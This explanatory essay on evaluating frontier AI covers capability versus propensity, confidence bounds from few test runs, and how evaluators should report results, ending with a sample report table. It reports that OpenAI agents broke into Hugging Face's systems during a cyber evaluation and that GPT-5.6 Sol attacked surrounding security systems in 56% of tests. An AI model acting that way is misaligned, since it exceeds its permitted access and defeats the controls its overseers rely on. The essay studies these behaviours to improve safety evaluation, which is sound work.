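An AI system's capability to do something is different from its *tendency* to do it, which is how often it does it when it has the opportunity. (Researchers often call this a propensity.) A locksmith, for example, can break into houses but normally doesn't. Evaluators measure a capability by telling the model to do the task and helping it succeed. To measure a tendency, they have to give the model an opportunity to do the task without telling it to.

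OpenAI ran a test of this kind after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. The test gave models extremely hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra, the newer model, never did. Yet Astra was better at breaking through software barriers like those OpenAI uses internally. In a separate test of that ability, it succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one.

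Whether a model's capabilities or its tendencies matter more depends on where the danger comes from. Criminals will ask for what they want, so a model's good behaviour when left alone offers little protection against them, though its refusals do help. If a model might cause harm without anyone asking, its tendencies matter a great deal. OpenAI plans for both dangers, but its Critical threshold concerns only capability. That seems right for deciding when to add safeguards, because a tendency may change with a new prompt or a little more training.

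It is also hard to establish that a model has no tendency to fail. If Astra had taken this test ten times without failing, its failure rate could still be up to 26%. After 300 tests without a failure, the limit would be about 1%. Both limits apply only to situations like those in the test. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its account of Astra's alignment tests that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

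### Numbers or a verdict

Some people want evaluators to report success rates, intervals and conditions, and to omit the yes-or-no verdict or give it less weight. The evidence often doesn't support such a verdict. Suppose a developer had promised to act if a model finished the simulated attack more than half the time. Neither 3 successes in 10 attempts nor 6 in 10 would show whether the model's true success rate was above 50%, since both intervals include that figure, so a yes or a no would suggest too much certainty.

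*Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos Preview, reports that the version of the company's safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. It adds that these assessments involve judgment calls because the model scores near the maximum on many of the tests.

Critics worry that judgment calls let a developer do what it was going to do anyway. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic's formal testing couldn't keep up with its models, and that the company went ahead "on the basis of vibes". He argues that if a model does extremely well on every test for some property, the developer should either presume that it has the property or find better tests. He insists that "thresholds exist for a reason", while accepting that a model may only just have passed.

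His argument is strongest when the developer has a financial interest in the result. A company that wants to release a model can nearly always find something wrong with a test after seeing the score. The flaws may be real, as they often are in tests of animals. Choosing a rule beforehand makes it harder for the company to find flaws only when it dislikes the result. A long table of intervals doesn't have this effect because it doesn't commit anyone to anything in advance.

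But an evaluation should also report the numbers behind a binding verdict. MCNAIR published an independent review of Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 doesn't reach CB-2, and pointed out that the conclusion depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Outsiders can make this kind of criticism only if they can see the evidence behind the verdict. Without it, they can only decide whether to trust the company.

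The two positions are compatible if the rule is based on the interval. For example, a developer could commit to adding safeguards unless the upper bound on a model's success rate is below 10%. After ten failures in ten runs, the bound would be 26%, so the safeguards would apply. The developer would need at least 29 runs without a success to avoid adding safeguards. This gives "cannot rule out" an exact meaning and stops developers from benefiting from too little testing. The rule would still work badly if weak prompts or tools caused the failures, so it would also have to specify the test conditions.

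Publishing the results for each task also helps. Irregular reports that, on ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average and at least once on nine. It might have succeeded about two thirds of the time on each of the nine, or always on five and less than a quarter of the time on the other four. Someone deciding which systems to protect first would want to know which of these happened. On Irregular's set of 226 challenges, Astra solved 39% of those labelled "hard" but only 30% of those labelled "medium". The labels were predictions of difficulty, and results for each challenge would help to show where they were wrong.

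### A sample report

The sample below uses the institute's results for the later version of Mythos Preview. The interval is calculated from the number of runs. The threshold in the last row is invented to show how a verdict fits with the other entries.

| Entry | Sample report | What it lets a reader decide |
|---|---|---|
| System | Claude Mythos Preview, the later of two versions | Whether the result applies to the model in front of them |
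| Task | Finish a 32-step simulated attack when told to | Whether this is about capability or tendency (here, capability) |
| Attempts | 10 | How much weight to give the result |
| Successes | 6 | Whether the model can do it at all |
| 95% interval | 26% to 88% | Whether the rate is clearly above or below a level they care about |
| Conditions | Up to 100 million tokens per run, access to the network already gained, no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms | How far to expect the same result elsewhere |
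| Comparison group | Earlier version, 3 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10; human experts, an estimated 20 hours | Whether the model adds much to what was already possible |
| Verdict | Reaches the threshold of one complete run, so safeguards apply; no verdict on defended networks | What the developer has to do now |

Different readers would use different rows. A developer bound by this threshold needs only the successes, because one would have been enough to meet it. The head of security at a company with a well-defended network should pay most attention to the conditions, because the institute says it can't be sure that the model could attack such a network. A government comparing two models needs the intervals, which are too wide to show that this version finishes more often than GPT-5.5.

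The human entry is the weakest because it is an estimate of how long experts would take. It doesn't include how many would finish, so readers can't use it to work out what share of experts the model outperforms.

A fuller report would also list how far each run got. If all four unfinished runs stopped at the same step, a better tool or a single hint might turn them into successes, and 60% would be a serious underestimate. If they stopped at four different steps, no such easy improvement would be available. Evaluators can't always publish everything about the tasks. OpenAI and Irregular withheld details of the flaws that Astra found because some may still be in software that people use. Evaluators could still number the tasks and publish the result of every attempt at each one.
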